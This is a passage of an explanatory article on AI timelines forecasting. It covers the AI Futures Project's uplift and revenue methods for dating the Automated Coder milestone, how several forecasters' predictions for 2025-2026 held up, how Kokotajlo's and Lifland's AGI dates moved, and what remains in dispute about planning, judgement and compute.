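In August, the AI Futures Project also reduced its reliance on time horizons, because it is uncertain which horizon AC requires and how much easier later doublings get. Its forecasters added two other ways to estimate when AC will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on AI companies' revenue.

They gave the most weight to coding speed-up, which they call uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of this method extrapolates the uplift minus 1:

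months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts AC in May 2028, counting from mid-August 2026. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months until AC | Date |
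|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at AC | 25 | September 2028 |

The requirement now has much less influence on the date, since raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. How much AI helps today is more uncertain. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average uplift of 4, but employees may overestimate the benefit.

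The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the first figure is a median for some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric mean. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower.

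The revenue method fits a curve to the leading AI company's revenue as its models improve, then estimates how much the company would earn when AC arrives. In April, a member of the AI Futures Project had suggested that one sign of AC would be revenue from AI coding approaching the combined pay of all software engineers. If AC corresponds to 100 times today's revenue and revenue grows sixfold a year, AC would be 2.6 years away. With a threshold of ten times today's revenue, it would be 1.3 years away. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

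All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But each forecaster chose the parameters for all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if three groups had worked separately. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift estimates.

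They also clarified that their dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Someone who expects regulation or a deliberate pause would predict later dates even if they agreed with every parameter.

Current uplift reflects the weaknesses that force people to supervise agents, including poor planning. It can't reflect obstacles that matter only once AI does most of the work. Halstead, one of the forecasters, gives the example of models whose technical skills improve faster than their judgement and trustworthiness. In that case, the uplift trend could continue for a while but slow before reaching 20.

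## Whose forecasts have held up, and has the disagreement narrowed?

Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve in 2025 and 2026 at tasks with checkable answers. Forecasters with short timelines came closest, but they moved their dates by years, both earlier and later. People who follow AI closely disagree less than they did in 2023, though a large panel of experts still expects AGI around 2050. Much of the argument has moved from whether agents can finish long tasks to whether they have good judgement, and whether research can go much faster without more compute.

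### Was progress faster or slower than forecast?

Greenblatt's changing forecasts show how hard the trend was to read at the time. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. By August, the very fast progress he had thought possible had not happened, and he lowered the chance to 15%. In a spring 2026 post for Redwood Research, he raised it to just under 30% because several new models had beaten his expectations.

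In his August forecast, Greenblatt also expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days. At that pace, GPT-5's first measurement of 2 hours 17 minutes would grow to about 15 hours by November 2026, or 23 hours if we start from METR's later figure of 3.6 hours. METR's November results point to about 40 hours, so the pace he forecast was too slow, though nobody can score a probability for 2029 yet.

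Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In March, she called her software forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours. METR's figure of about 40 hours is at the edge of her January range and well below her March guess. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach only about 52 hours by the end of December. METR's new collection includes open-ended tasks that are harder for models, so her March guess may still be right for the kind of task she had in mind.

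The *AI 2027* scenario gave forecasters many more predictions to check. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, something the scenario expected after 13 months takes 20. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90%.

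Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping related ones, would have raised the February average from 65% to 75%. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures like benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that this measure was behind mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. An *AI 2027* author replied to Second Thoughts that revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast.

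The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts, but other forecasters did worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of results with forecasts by several groups, including the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute runs this panel, which consists of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). The table combines Todd's comparisons with some of Lifland and Kokotajlo's.

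| Forecaster | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Most LEAP forecasters | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
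| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, gave a 7% chance that AI would do so by the end of 2027.

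Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old and new trends. He also underestimated small gains on hard tests. If a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Forecasts about the wider economy did better. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. The heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd finds that expecting their six-month promises to take 6 to 18 months would have worked well.

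Redwood Research quotes Anthropic's March 2025 forecast that AI matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. METR judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, which suggests that the predicted date is at least a little too early.

### How did the sceptics do?

The sceptics' predictions about software tasks did badly. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) expected language models to approach a plateau, with steeply diminishing returns. Instead, the best measured time horizon grew about 40-fold between that post and November 2026.

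*A Bear Case* also predicted that gains from RL would not extend meaningfully beyond easily checked work. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's GDPval test consists of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, and many of the tasks have no single correct answer. According to Wiblin, the best models beat human professionals on about 40% of these tasks in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. But the later graders were AI models, and METR's staff still found models' designs for new evaluations useless.

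Ruthenis and a reader who expected faster progress agreed that their dispute would be settled by whether AI gained a general ability to stay on track through long projects. The reader thought AI had been gaining this ability and would continue to, while Ruthenis expected little progress for several years. The reader was right about software, but the dispute about a general ability is still unsettled. Ruthenis's main prediction, that AGI would need a new idea and probably arrive in the 2030s, can't be tested for years.

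By his own count in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, got 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 right. Some of these don't distinguish him from the people he criticises. He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, but Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI at the time was 2027 or 2028. He also predicted that agents would be unreliable, but *AI 2027* likewise described the agents of mid-2025 as impressive in theory and unreliable in practice. His prediction that AGI will not arrive in 2027 is a better test, because the AI Futures Project now thinks that prediction could easily be wrong.

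Other sceptics changed their minds quickly. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he compared them to a powerful alien tool. A reviewer at The Argument was struck by how badly 2025 predictions had done when they were based on a general like or dislike of AI.

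### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests partly on a 2021 post that predicted the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the post got nearly everything right, apart from a few errors such as predicting that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, when it did so in 2022. Scott Alexander, who wrote that assessment, is not a neutral judge, because he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

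Kokotajlo's dates for AGI have moved a lot. He and Lifland define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The table gives the year by which each thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. The figures up to January 2026 come from Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April figures are based on the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project reported.

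| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart in April 2026. Most of the change came from Lifland, who wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks in 2022. Kokotajlo's median moved about three years later in 2025 and early 2026, then moved earlier again.

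In April 2026, Kokotajlo also moved his date for the Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project cited faster growth in time horizons and the growing use of coding agents. It also gave a little weight to the views of some respected researchers at AI companies, who still expected automated research even sooner.

The largest change came on 10 November. All the project's forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and they give a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. His colleague Brendan Halstead gave only a 60% chance of reaching the easier AC milestone by January 2030.

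Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason. The 1.7-fold speed-up they derived from it is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

How much such a surprise should change a forecast depends on how much the forecaster trusts METR's estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives the speed-up a 4% chance, then reads a report that is ten times as likely to appear if the speed-up is real as if it is not. The chance rises to about 29%. The report would have to be 56 times as likely to raise the chance to 70%. The surprise may also mean that the forecasting model was too confident, in which case 4% was the wrong starting estimate.

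For one estimate, Lifland and colleagues assumed METR's figure was correct and kept only the simulated futures that matched it. This gave a median of February 2027 for SAR. Simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. One extended the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, and another extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its work it has automated. These methods don't all depend on METR's estimate, but most use data from Anthropic, so an error in how Anthropic measures its progress could affect several of them.

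### Did Kokotajlo move AGI to 2034?

News reports in January 2026 said the *AI 2027* forecasters had pushed their dates back by years. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. In October, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2034.

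In January, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was December 2030. According to Lifland, several newspapers had attributed to Kokotajlo dates from the project's website, which by default showed a forecast based on Lifland's settings. Voss's article also presented a date for superintelligence as a date for AGI, which the project expects earlier. By October the article was out of date too, because Kokotajlo had brought his forecast forward in April.

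The starting point of 2027 was wrong too. It was the year the forecasters considered most likely when they published the scenario, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. The most likely year can be earlier than the median because a forecast usually has a long tail of later dates. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other single year, and still think AGI is more likely to arrive after 2030 than before. Comparing an old most-likely year with a new median therefore overstates how far the forecast moved.

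Kokotajlo did move to later dates during 2025, as the reports said, but by two or three years instead of seven.

### What do forecasters expect now?

Recent forecasts concern different events, some of them undefined. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't say what would count as AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction fairly. By the report's own assessment, two of its ten predictions for the previous year were correct, five were partly correct and three were wrong.

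Lee summarises LEAP's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel's median date is 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that panellists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. That agreement could come years after AGI is first developed.

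In the table, "parity" is the point at which an organisation would rather lose all the people working in a field than go back to the AI of 2020. Dates are medians unless otherwise noted.

| Milestone | Forecaster and date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Automated Coder | Lifland, April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
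| Parity in AI research | Cotra, spring 2026 | Early 2030 |
| Parity in AI research and development | Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Early 2031 |
| Full automation of AI research and development | Wiblin, July 2026 | Plausible in 2028, but could take until the mid-2030s |
| TED-AI | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| AGI, by agreement of the panel | LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | 2050 |
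| AGI | Marcus, for 2026 | Not in 2026 or 2027 |
| Automation of all remote work | Erdil, April 2025 | About 2045 |

As of December 2025, about 1,700 forecasters on the platform Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in October 2027. That milestone requires an AI to pass only a short list of tests, so it is much easier than most milestones in the table.

The disagreement has narrowed among people who have debated timelines for years. In the 2023 dialogue, the median forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil for automating 99% of remote jobs were about 2027, 2036 and 2063, respectively. Kokotajlo is still close to his 2023 date. By spring 2026, Cotra expected AI to reach parity in maintaining and improving the whole chain of AI production, including factories and mines, in mid-2032. Erdil had moved to about 2045. These are different milestones, but the gap between the earliest and latest dates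 has roughly halved from 36 years, mostly because the later dates moved earlier.

The disagreement has narrowed much less in the wider panel. Among experts who answered both surveys, the share who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, but their median for AGI is still more than 20 years after the AI Futures Project's date for SAR. The survey closed in May, before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and before METR's report on Anthropic, so the panel's views may have changed since. Murphy and colleagues also found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if all their medians matched.

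### Is the dispute still about planning?

Planning is no longer the main point of dispute for well-specified software projects. Wiblin notes that agents became useful at the end of 2025 without any visible progress on continual learning, which many sceptics had considered necessary. As far as he can tell, more training and RL just made each step reliable enough for long chains of steps to succeed.

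When Greenblatt tried to automate his own safety research, Claude Opus 4.5 at first often skipped large parts of a task. He fixed much of this with better instructions and better software for coordinating agents, and the main problem became poor judgement, such as making weak choices or considering a result good when it wasn't. On larger software projects, the agents still stopped too early and made mistakes because they lost sight of the goal. He thought a person could correct many of these mistakes with 15 minutes of advice a day.

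AI models have much more trouble with planning when nobody has specified the work. Wiblin describes two real businesses that the company Andon Labs has put under the control of AI models. The AI running a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged an electricity supply, but it also missed ordering deadlines and bought 120 eggs, which the café has no means of cooking. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI running a shop in San Francisco handled daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. Many new cafés run by people also fail, so the losses are weak evidence that the AI plans badly. The shop AI's neglect of strategy is better evidence, though it is hard to say whether better planning or better judgement would correct it.

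Cotra suggests that the ability to plan over very long periods may matter less than it seems. People routinely split year-long projects among a team. If most long projects can be split this way, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. The dispute would then be about whether an agent can do that two-month task.

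Forecasters would disagree about compute for research even if AI planned perfectly. Wiblin says a company that replaced all its researchers with AI might make progress only twice as fast, or 10 or 20 times as fast. In July 2026, a report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argued that even millions of automated researchers might not bring a rapid take-off, because only so much research can happen in parallel. An experiment that depends on the result of an earlier one has to wait for it, however many researchers there are.

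Some milestones depend on adoption much more than others. An AI company can reach SAR using only its own computers and staff, while automating all remote work requires millions of employers to change how they operate. LEAP forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, which was higher than expected but still a small share of all work. Someone could accept the AI Futures Project's date for SAR and still agree with Erdil that automating most remote jobs will take much longer, if they think research at AI companies will run into a compute shortage before it changes the rest of the economy.
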